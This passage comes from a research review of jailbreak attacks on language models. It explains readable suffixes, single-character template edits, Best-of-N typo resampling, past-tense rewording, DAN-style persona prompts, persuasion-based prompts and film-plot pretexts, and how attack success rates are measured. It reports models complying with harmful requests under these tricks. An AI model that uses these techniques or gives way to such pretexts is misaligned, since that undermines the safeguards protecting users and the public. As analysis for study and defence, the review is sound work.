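Methods published the following year did better. AdvPrompter trains a language model to write suffixes that serve both objectives, and *GASP* (2024) has the same objectives but doesn't need access to the target's internals. GASP's suffixes had low perplexity under every scoring model. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 23 for its fluent suffixes and 29,885 for GCG's.

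Readable text may be more effective than gibberish as well as harder to filter. On Llama-3.2-3B, *GAS-Leak-LLM* found that meaningful suffixes consistently worked better than meaningless ones. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, which uses language models to write and refine readable attacks. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's injections succeeded up to 45.2% of the time and GCG's up to 24.1%. On GPT-5, where TAP could revise its attempts but GCG had to rely on transfer, TAP reached 4.7% and GCG stayed below 1%.

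The same study casts doubt on the value of GCG's gradients. A version of GCG that proposed replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for the standard version. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that the gradient barely helps rank the tokens on GCG's shortlist.

A program optimises readable suffixes, like GCG's, to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. But it makes more sense to group them with other readable attacks, such as rewording and social engineering, than with gibberish. A filter cannot reject them for being improbable, so it has to judge what they mean. They probably also depend less on hijacking attention, as Ben-Tov and colleagues' tests suggest.

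## How small a change of wording can be enough?

On models from 2023 and 2024, adding one character, scrambling some letters or changing the tense could turn a refusal into an answer. The strongest models of 2026 resist most fixed tricks of this kind. The effect of the edits themselves is easy to overstate, because some change what is being requested, and some attacks succeed largely because the attacker tries so many times.

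Some edits, such as misspelling, encoding or translation, change only the form of a request. Others rephrase it, which changes its meaning slightly but keeps the same goal. The customer who wants the soup recipe could ask how the cooks made the soup last winter, or ask for an encyclopedia article about it.

### Testing whether the edit matters

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a request that it usually refuses may eventually succeed with no change at all. If researchers send the plain request once and edited versions 100 times, they cannot tell how much of the success comes from the editing. To find out, they have to send the unchanged request equally often. For $N$ tries, the effect of the edit is

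$$\Delta(N)=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{edited}}(N)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{unchanged}}(N)$$

They also have to check that the edited request still asks for the same thing. Suppose the customer changes "the recipe for your soup" to "a recipe for a soup like yours", which the chatbot can reasonably answer without giving away the secret. A judge that only checks for refusals would count a generic recipe as a jailbreak, while one that compares the reply with the original request would count it as a failed attack.

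### One character at the end of the template

While running another experiment, Lin, Brown and colleagues accidentally added a space to the end of the chat template, after the marker where the model's reply begins, and found that Vicuna-7B often stopped refusing harmful requests (*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, 2025). They then sent 100 AdvBench requests to a range of open models, with and without the space. The table shows how often some of the models gave a harmful answer.

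| Model | Nothing added | Space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Falcon answered 73% of the requests without the space and 84% with it, so the space added only 11 percentage points. On Vicuna and the original Llama, the space accounts for nearly all of the answered requests. It cannot have changed the requests' meaning, because their text stayed the same.

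Someone typing into a chat window cannot edit the template, and the researchers present the extra character as a way to probe models, not as a practical attack. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, and when they checked 80 replies by hand, this method was right for 74. Some punctuation marks also had high success rates, but these more often produced gibberish that was not really harmful.

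The likely cause is the way models divide text into tokens. In ordinary English, a space usually belongs to the same token as the word after it, so a space is rarely a token by itself. When the researchers ran 10,000 samples of web text through the tokenizers of six model families, these lone spaces came before a number at least 96% of the time for five of the six. When a reply starts with a lone space, the model is therefore likely to continue with a number, and a reply that starts with a number tends to become a list instead of a refusal. With the space added, Vicuna began 82% of its replies with a number and Mistral 97%, compared with none for either model without it. ChatGLM never began with a number, yet the attack's success rate against it also rose sharply, so this explanation does not cover every model.

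The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 by adding characters through the companies' programming interfaces. Adding a space did not help, but adding the character "1" raised the success rate from 0% to 28% on Claude and from 19% to 58% on GPT-3.5. This fits the idea that the start of a list makes a refusal less likely.

Training can remove much of the weakness. After Vicuna was retrained on 1,000 ordinary examples with a space at the start, the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 99% after the same training without the spaces. Attacks using other punctuation marks still worked.

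### Random typing errors, thousands of times

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that resends a harmful request with new random changes each time, until one version draws a harmful reply or 10,000 have been tried. The attack shuffles the middle letters of longer words, mixes capitals with lower-case letters, and occasionally replaces a character with its neighbour in the standard computer character set. "How do you make the tomato soup?" might become "hOw Do yOU mKAe tHe tMoaTO sOvP?" Each version is sent as a separate message, and the results of earlier tries don't affect later ones.

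On 159 HarmBench requests, the method succeeded on 89% with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. With only 100 tries per request, it reached 50% on GPT-4o for $9. The researchers read every reply their automatic judge had flagged, since a judge that makes occasional mistakes will make many in 10,000 tries. They counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

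To measure the effect of repetition alone, the researchers also sent each request 500 times unchanged. Gemini 1.5 Pro had answered none of the unchanged requests on a single try. In 500 tries with random changes it answered 24%, 3.5 times its rate for 500 unchanged tries. The unchanged rate was therefore about 7%, and $\Delta(500)$ was about 17 percentage points. Across the three models in this comparison, the random changes multiplied the success rate by between 3.5 and 22. The changes clearly matter, but the control stopped at 500 tries, so there is no such comparison for the headline results, which used 10,000.

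Another test set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one, and at zero it almost never does. Repeating an unchanged request at this setting barely raised the success rate. Best-of-N still worked, though its success rate fell by 0.7% on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Varying the prompt can apparently substitute for much of the randomness in the replies.

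Hughes and colleagues found no pattern to which edits worked. They sent each successful prompt another 100 times at the original temperature and got harmful replies 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the prompts had therefore succeeded partly by luck, and someone who copied one would often get a refusal. Some requests were consistently harder to get answered than others, and the order of difficulty was similar for most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

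The success rate rose with the number of tries in a fairly regular way, which the researchers described with a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=aN^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between models. If $b$ is 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries halve the left-hand side, so a success rate of 25% would rise to 50%, and another tenfold increase would raise it to about 71%. Using only the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the results for 10,000 text prompts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

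*Escaping Alignment* (2026), however, reports that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and attributes a faster rise at very large $N$ to the limited number of requests in the test sets. It also points out that averaging over requests with different chances of success is already known to produce power laws. The shape of the curve is therefore poor evidence that misspellings have any special effect on a model.

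*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) partially retested Best-of-N on somewhat newer models, along with two other kinds of readable or reworded prompt. It scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. The results were moderate, with all three kinds of prompt scoring below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. These scores are not success rates, so they do not directly show whether Best-of-N had become weaker since 2024.

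### Encodings and translations

In their strongest models, developers seem to have largely closed the gap in safety training that Base64 requests exploited in 2023. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that six fixed disguises, including Base64, character ciphers and a request for an encyclopedia article, almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

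Franco calls the remaining weakness "contextual, not lexical", because the attacks that still succeeded changed the apparent purpose of the request instead of its spelling. But the test used each disguise only once per request, so it does not show how well these models would resist thousands of random variations.

The evidence on translation is mixed. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) cites studies in which training a model to refuse in English also made it refuse in other languages. Lin, Brown and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models that refused requests in English and Chinese often answered the same requests in languages with little training text. Both findings could be correct, since a model may represent a sentence in a common language much as it represents the English version, but handle a rarer language less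 well. The measured success of translation also depends on which judge scores the responses.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that this overlap between languages explains why refusals can survive translation. But they argue that a model has to represent the past and present tenses differently because they differ in meaning, so refusals learned in one tense might not carry over to the other.

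### Asking in the past tense

To test this, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, as questions about the past. They allowed 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if any of them worked. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives success rates for some of the models, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
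|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The paper does not state how many times the researchers sent each direct request, so the first two columns may not be a fair comparison. But repetition cannot explain the whole difference, because a single past-tense rewording succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. Future-tense rewordings had the same 20 tries as past-tense ones, yet the past tense did better on every model, and about ten times as well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The future tense still usually beat the direct request by a wide margin, so some of the effect probably comes from turning a command into a question.

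Putting a request in the past tense may also change its meaning. For example, a request to write an advertisement for a soup might become a question about how restaurants used to advertise their soups, and a good answer to that would be some history or general advice. The attack worked better when general knowledge was enough than when a request called for something very specific, such as a poem about a particular event. On the o1 models, the researchers noticed many replies that were less useful to an attacker, such as advice on how to write an article instead of the article itself. GPT-4, as the judge, had counted many such replies as successes. With a stricter judge, the success rate fell from 88% to 65% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

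Rewording also helped requests get past a separate filter. The service running the o1 models blocked an average of 78% of direct requests before the model answered, but only 27% of requests reworded into the past tense.

The researchers could train GPT-3.5 to resist the attack, but this made it refuse more harmless questions. They trained it on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model refused 22% of harmless questions on similar topics, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2%, it wrongly refused only 6%, but the attack still worked on 24% of requests. These results support the explanation that safety training had not covered the past tense. The wrongful refusals also make it awkward to defend a model by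 adding examples of every known rewording.

Some later models resist the past tense better. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that OpenAI's o3 was more resistant overall than the Claude models in the same test. o3 failed mainly when requests were disguised in particular ways or written in languages with little training text. The comparison may be unfair to Claude, because a manual review suggested that the automatic scoring had penalised its more nuanced refusals.

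### A small change after a fix

In June 2026, the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, had changed a word or two in a prompt that was circulating online. ChatGPT then produced graphic violent and sexual images that the prompt did not ask for. OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026).

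The researchers said that slight changes made the prompt work again. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published in July, suggests that OpenAI had added a simple filter without changing the model's underlying tendency. That would fit what happened, but outsiders cannot see which safeguards OpenAI changed.

The case is a good example of how narrow a fix can be, but it is weaker evidence of the effect of particular words. Mindgard doesn't report success rates or how many times it tried each wording. The prompt also left the subject of the image open, so a new version didn't have to preserve the meaning of a refused request.

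Mindgard found that the same prompt also worked on Grok. However, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tested it, and that Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Without a count of those attempts, we can't tell how much of the success on Grok came from the wording rather than from repetition.

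## How does social engineering work in a single prompt?

A social-engineering prompt gives the model a false reason to comply. The request can stay in plain words, because the deception is in the story around it. In computer security, where the term comes from, social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person instead of breaking into a machine. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1966 study in which nurses followed improper medical orders more often when a caller claimed to be a doctor. Someone deceiving a person can build trust gradually and respond to doubts, but a single-prompt attack has to fit the whole pretext into one message.

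### The main forms

The table shows how a customer might use each form to get the soup recipe, and which parts of a model's training probably make it work.

| Form | What the customer does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | Tells the chatbot to play a chef who keeps no secrets | Training to follow instructions, and an ability to imitate many kinds of speaker |
| Fiction | Asks for a story in which a cook reads the recipe aloud | Pretraining on stories, and training to help with creative writing |
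| Claimed authority or profession | Claims to be the new head chef | Text in which people defer to experts, and training to suit answers to the user |
| Research or testing pretext | Claims to be checking how well the chatbot keeps secrets | Training to help with research and security work |
| False policy text | Adds an official-looking notice that the recipe is now public | Training to obey the operator's instructions |
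| Appeal to emotion | Says that a sick relative longs to taste the soup again | Text in which people help those in distress, and training that rewards kind replies |

All six forms set a model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse, a conflict that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. Most of the explanations in the right-hand column are plausible but untested, though the one for personas has some experimental support. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that measures how far a model has moved from its default character, the helpful assistant. Pushing the activity along this direction changed how fully a model took on other roles and how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded.

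A claim about the user's identity or purpose is hard to handle because the model usually cannot check it. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a list of common scams to find out whether their parents have fallen for one. A scammer could send the same message, so the model must either risk helping a scammer or refuse someone worried about their parents.

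### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known persona is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The user tells ChatGPT to become a character that has escaped its rules, says repeatedly that the rules no longer apply, and makes up a score that drops with every refusal. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the earliest example in its collection to a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants began to appear on other forums about a month later.

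Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the people sharing these were probably amateurs, since 79% of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public sites, to avoid detection.

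Sorting the jailbreaks by similarity of wording produced 131 groups, of which only 11 contained nine or more prompts. One consists of DAN and its close variants. Another adds several tricks to the persona, such as a claim that ChatGPT is running in developer mode. Its prompts average 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN group. In a third group, the model has to play two characters, one that answers normally and one that always contradicts the first. In other groups, the user claims that the conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules, or asks for every answer as a narrative.

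To measure how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 groups and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy did not allow. They asked each question five times with each prompt. The table shows how often the models answered.

| Model | Question alone | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
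| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The first column is high because the questions included requests for legal opinions, financial advice and political campaign material, which the models often answered anyway. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak and 90% with one, because some of the personas made it refuse. The jailbreaks made much more difference to questions about illegal activity, where the share GPT-3.5 answered rose from 5% to 52%. The last column gives the results for the most successful of 55 prompts, which a user could copy, so it overstates what a typical prompt achieved. Longer prompts were not significantly more successful.

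### Turning persuasion into automatic rewrites

Persuasion gives a model reasons to comply, much as one person might give them to another, whereas personas and fiction tell it what to do. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques in 13 strategies, drawn from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing. The techniques include logical argument, expert endorsement, compliments, appeals to shared values, time pressure, false promises and threats. The paper defines each one and gives a harmless example, such as persuading someone to quit smoking by describing the health risks.

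Zeng and colleagues then automated the process:

1. They had GPT-4 write three persuasive versions of one harmful request for each technique, 120 in all.
2. They trained GPT-3.5 on these examples, so that it could turn a plain request and the name of a technique into a persuasive prompt.
3. They gave this rewriting model new requests and sent the results to the target model.
4. GPT-4 compared each reply with the original request and scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success.

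In the first experiment, the rewriting model turned 42 requests into 33,600 prompts. The target, another version of GPT-3.5, refused the plain requests. Logical arguments and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, and succeeded with more than 60% of prompts in some areas of risk. Threats generally did badly. The best technique depended on the subject. Logic worked well on requests for unauthorised legal practice but less well on political campaigning, where negative emotion did better.

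The paper's most quoted result comes from its second experiment, in which Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had already worked and tested it on 50 AdvBench requests. The attack succeeded on 92% of the requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, 94% with GPT-3.5 and 92% with GPT-4. However, each request got up to ten trials, and a trial meant trying all 40 techniques, each in a new session. A request could therefore take up to 400 prompts, so the results combine the effects of persuasion and repetition. The first experiment is better evidence for persuasion itself because it counted every prompt separately.

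With three trials, or up to 120 prompts, the attack succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4. PAIR succeeded on 54%, and GCG suffixes made on open models succeeded on none. But persuasion failed on every request to Claude 1 and Claude 2. The attack also succeeded sooner on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may follow a persuasive argument better.

### The Wharton experiments

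Researchers at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, compared individual persuasion techniques with matched controls. They worked with the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who popularised seven principles of persuasion:

- **Authority:** people defer to experts and officials.
- **Commitment:** people who have agreed to something small tend to agree to something larger.
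- **Liking:** people help those who praise or resemble them.
- **Reciprocity:** people return favours.
- **Scarcity:** people value what is rare or about to run out.
- **Social proof:** people do what others do.
- **Unity:** people favour members of their own group.

In the 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone. In one persuasive prompt, the user says that a world-famous AI developer promised the model would help, while in the control the promise comes from a man who knows nothing about AI. They ran 1,000 conversations for every combination of request, principle and version, 28,000 in total. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive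 ones.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published in *PNAS* in May 2026. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, how to synthesise six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, 500 per combination, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

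The table gives the compliance rate for each principle, first with the control and then with the persuasive prompt.

| Principle | Insult (2025) | Lidocaine (2025) | Six substances, three models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
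| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |
| **All principles** | 28.1% → 67.4% | 38.5% → 76.5% | 35.3% → 51.3% |

In the 2026 study, persuasion raised average compliance for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to one company's training. A 2025 check using three other insults and two other drugs in 70,000 further conversations also found an average increase of about 28 percentage points.

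Some of these results come from two-turn conversations rather than single prompts. The commitment prompts, which produced the largest increase in 2026, take two turns because the model first has to grant a smaller request. The other six principles raised average compliance from about 34% to 46% that year. In 2025, the scarcity and reciprocity prompts also took two turns. The four principles that used one message raised compliance from about 36% to 66%.

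Results for the control prompts also vary enormously. In 2025, GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine in 0.7% of conversations with one control prompt and 99.9% with another, although neither was supposed to be persuasive. The 2026 controls ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread more than twice as large as the average effect of persuasion. Incidental differences in wording can evidently matter more than the principle being tested, which supports Meincke and colleagues' warning against using their results to rank the principles.

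Press coverage has mixed up the two studies. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, which Penn Today carried under the same title in July 2026, describes the newer study but says that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance. Persuasion more than doubled the compliance rate in the 2025 study, but raised it by less than half in the 2026 study.

### How serious the requests were

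The requests in the 2025 study were mild. An insult that the user has asked for harms nobody, and lidocaine is a common medicine. The 2026 substances were more serious and included an opiate, a barbiturate and an anabolic steroid. But Meincke and colleagues used a pilot test to choose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained. This made an effect easier to detect, but the results do not show how persuasion affects requests that models always refuse. In an earlier pilot with GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half the cases, because in the others the model nearly always complied or nearly always refused anyway.

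The 2026 compliance rates also include partial answers, which named the chemicals but left out details such as quantities or temperatures. Another language model scored the responses. On a sample of conversations, its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people (a correlation of about 0.73). The sample contained 70 conversations, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026). All three target models were their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, so the study does not show how the largest models would respond.

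### Human-like weakness or learned text?

Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that they behave as if they had human motives, but do not claim that a model feels flattered or obliged. They attribute this behaviour to the many passages in the training text where someone agrees after receiving an expert's instruction or a favour, which make agreement more likely when the same cues appear in a prompt. Human raters then reward polite and cooperative answers, which may strengthen the pattern. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also traces the weakness to training on human dialogue.

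If this is right, models resemble people here because they learned from text that people wrote. How far the resemblance goes is still an open question. A person who generally defers to authority will tend to do so whatever the exact wording, but a model's learned association between words could be strong with one phrasing and absent with another.

Several results suggest that the models behave more like the second description. The 2025 effects were about ten times as large as those typical of experiments on people. Commitment was always the most reliable principle, but the ranking of the others changed from one request to another. The ranking also changes between models. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) had a language model rewrite the 520 AdvBench requests using each of Cialdini's principles and sent the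 rewritten requests to six open models. Authority was the most effective principle on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 and the least effective on Llama 3.

Commitment, the strongest principle in the Wharton study, ranked fifth or sixth out of seven on all six open models, most likely because these prompts were single messages. A model that hasn't replied yet has no earlier replies to be consistent with, so an attacker who only mentions a commitment loses most of the effect.

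Personality is only one possible explanation for such differences. *PsychJail* (2026), a study of multi-turn persuasion, found that four small models gave in to different kinds of appeal. It sketched a psychological profile for each model but treated the profiles as conjecture. Differences in training data would also produce different rankings of the appeals, and so would the particular sentences the researchers chose.

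In tests of the liking principle, one reasoning model wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up." According to Dolan, the researchers found that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a tactic, and that they had to hide time pressure among dull technical details to make it work. They also found that citing a survey of people made a model more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect. People also resist obvious manipulation and pay more attention to other people than to machines. But a model could learn both habits from human writing, so neither finding settles the question.

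### Film plots as a pretext

A prompt can also use fiction as an excuse for a harmful request, without any direct persuasion. In *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts*, Das, Raff and colleagues (2024) combined a short summary of a film's plot with a request for a guide to committing its crime in real life. They added an odd but readable sentence that a language model had made from a gibberish suffix, hoping it would keep the suffix's effect. In their first test, on a compressed version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, 35 of 209 such prompts got a reply with the highest harmfulness score.

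Their later results suggest that most of the successes came from the film, not the added sentence. Without that sentence, 8 of 15 prompts (53%) succeeded on Gemma-7B, 3 (20%) on GPT-3.5 and 5 (33%) on the compressed Llama 2. With a range of added sentences, the success rates over 285 prompts were 44%, 20% and 4%, which is no better on any of the three models and much worse on Llama. Fifteen prompts are too few for a precise comparison, but these results give no sign that a gibberish suffix still works after translation into English.

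The models were also old. The newest was Llama 3.1 8B, which gave one fully harmful reply in 285, and the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dated from January 2024. No zero-shot prompt got a harmful reply from GPT-4, which produced one only after ten worked examples. The judge rated the published reply 4 out of 5 for harmfulness, although it mostly turned the plot of *The Godfather Part II* into steps that anyone who had seen the film could have written, such as finding a headquarters and recruiting loyal followers.

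### Comparison with gibberish suffixes

Social engineering takes much less technical skill than a suffix search. GCG needs an open model, a powerful processor and thousands of trials, whereas anyone who can write a message can invent a pretext. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) makes the same point about natural-language jailbreaks in general, and the many one-time posters in Shen and colleagues' collection support it. Some skill still helps. The Wharton researchers had to adjust their prompts to make them work on newer models, and Zeng and colleagues trained a model to write the prompts.

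Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam compared their persuasive prompts with other methods on the same requests. In the persuasion column, an attack counts as a success if any of the seven rewrites worked.

| Model | Plain request | GCG | Persuasion | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 46.0% | 71.7% | 85.4% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 4.4% | 27.7% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 45.8% | 40.2% |
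| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 7.7% | 30.4% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 29.4% | 67.1% |

Both readable methods beat GCG on every model. PAIR, which revises its prompts after each failure, usually beat the fixed list of principles too. The absolute rates are less reliable, because the scoring relied on a list of refusal phrases. Llama 3 was scored as complying with 20% of the plain requests. But a second judge, which rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful information it contained, gave those replies an average of only 0.019, so most of the apparent successes must have contained little of use to an attacker.

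Readable prompts are also harder to detect. The persuasive prompts had an average perplexity of about 24, compared with about 15,900 for GCG's, so a perplexity filter that stops gibberish would let them through. Filtering by meaning is also difficult, because most of the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection resembled ordinary prompts for games and role-play. Three moderation tools from 2023 lowered those jailbreaks' average success rate on GPT-3.5 by only 2 to 9 percentage points, from 68.5%.

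Some defences change a prompt before the model reads it, to disrupt any attack it contains. Randomly changing characters can break a fragile suffix, but it had little effect on Zeng and colleagues' prompts. Their success rate did not fall on Llama 2 and fell by only 6 to 12 percentage points on GPT-4. Having a language model rephrase the prompts was more effective, cutting the success rate from 92% on both models to 34% on Llama 2 and 60% on GPT-4. A persuasive argument can still work after rephrasing because it does not depend on exact tokens.

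Developers can quickly patch a famous template, but the patch may block little else. Shen and colleagues tested their jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average success rate was 68.5% in March, 67.1% in June and 10.3% in November. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts, so it was apparently reacting to the jailbreak's wording rather than to a harmful request. When they put typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%, typically after about three attempts.

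Zeng and colleagues' rewrites share no template that a developer could block. Training a model to distrust every claim about a user's job or purpose would make it less useful to the real nurses, novelists and security researchers who make the same claims.

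## How is an attack's success measured?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which depends heavily on how many tries the attacker had, who or what judged the replies, and which requests were in the test. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reported a 3% rate for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while other studies reported rates from 20% to 66%.

### Counting goals or attempts

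Each harmful request in a test is a goal. Suppose there are $n$ goals and the attacker may collect up to $K$ replies for each. Let $y_{it}$ be the reply to attempt $t$ at goal $q_i$, and let the judge $J$ return 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The usual formula, as given by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\leq K\right]$$

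The term after the sum is 1 if any reply to that goal passes and 0 if none does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the formula gives the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead divide the number of successful prompts by the number of prompts sent.

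The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose a customer wants four secret recipes and sends the restaurant's chatbot ten prompts for each. Two prompts get the soup recipe, one gets the bread recipe, and the rest fail. The success rate is 50% counting goals (two of four recipes) and 7.5% counting attempts (three of 40 prompts).

### How repeated tries raise the rate

If every attempt at a goal is independent and has the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

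$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400, even though no single prompt is more effective. This calculation does not apply directly to a method such as PAIR, whose attempts are not independent.

Some requests are harder than others, so putting the average success rate into this formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is 1%, so the formula gives a 60% success rate after 90 attempts. The actual rate is 42%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%.

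Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation between requests to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. If $n$ is the number of tries already made and $N$ is a larger number, their estimate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constant $\alpha$ depends on how the chance of success varies across requests, and a small value means many requests almost never succeed. If an attack has reached a 50% success rate after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000. In the researchers' tests, predictions made from 100 tries differed from the actual rate at 1,000 by less than two percentage points on average.

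Attacks also improve at different rates as they get more tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that Best-of-N, which uses random typing errors, did worse than another method, ADV-LLM, on one try but better by 15 tries. The ranking of attacks may therefore depend on how many tries are allowed.

Some published comparisons give one attack far more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a test on Llama 2 13B in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG. Huang and colleagues left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens. For each request, they used the best of 392 replies from their method but only one reply from GCG.

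Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the sampling settings themselves mattered. On Llama 2, the success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. More random settings helped mainly by making repeated tries more productive.

In another test, they sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the study that the requests came from, 31% of the unchanged requests succeeded with one try each, while the best attack reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies' judges were not identical, so these numbers are not exactly comparable, but repetition could explain most of that attack's apparent advantage.

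### Kinds of judge

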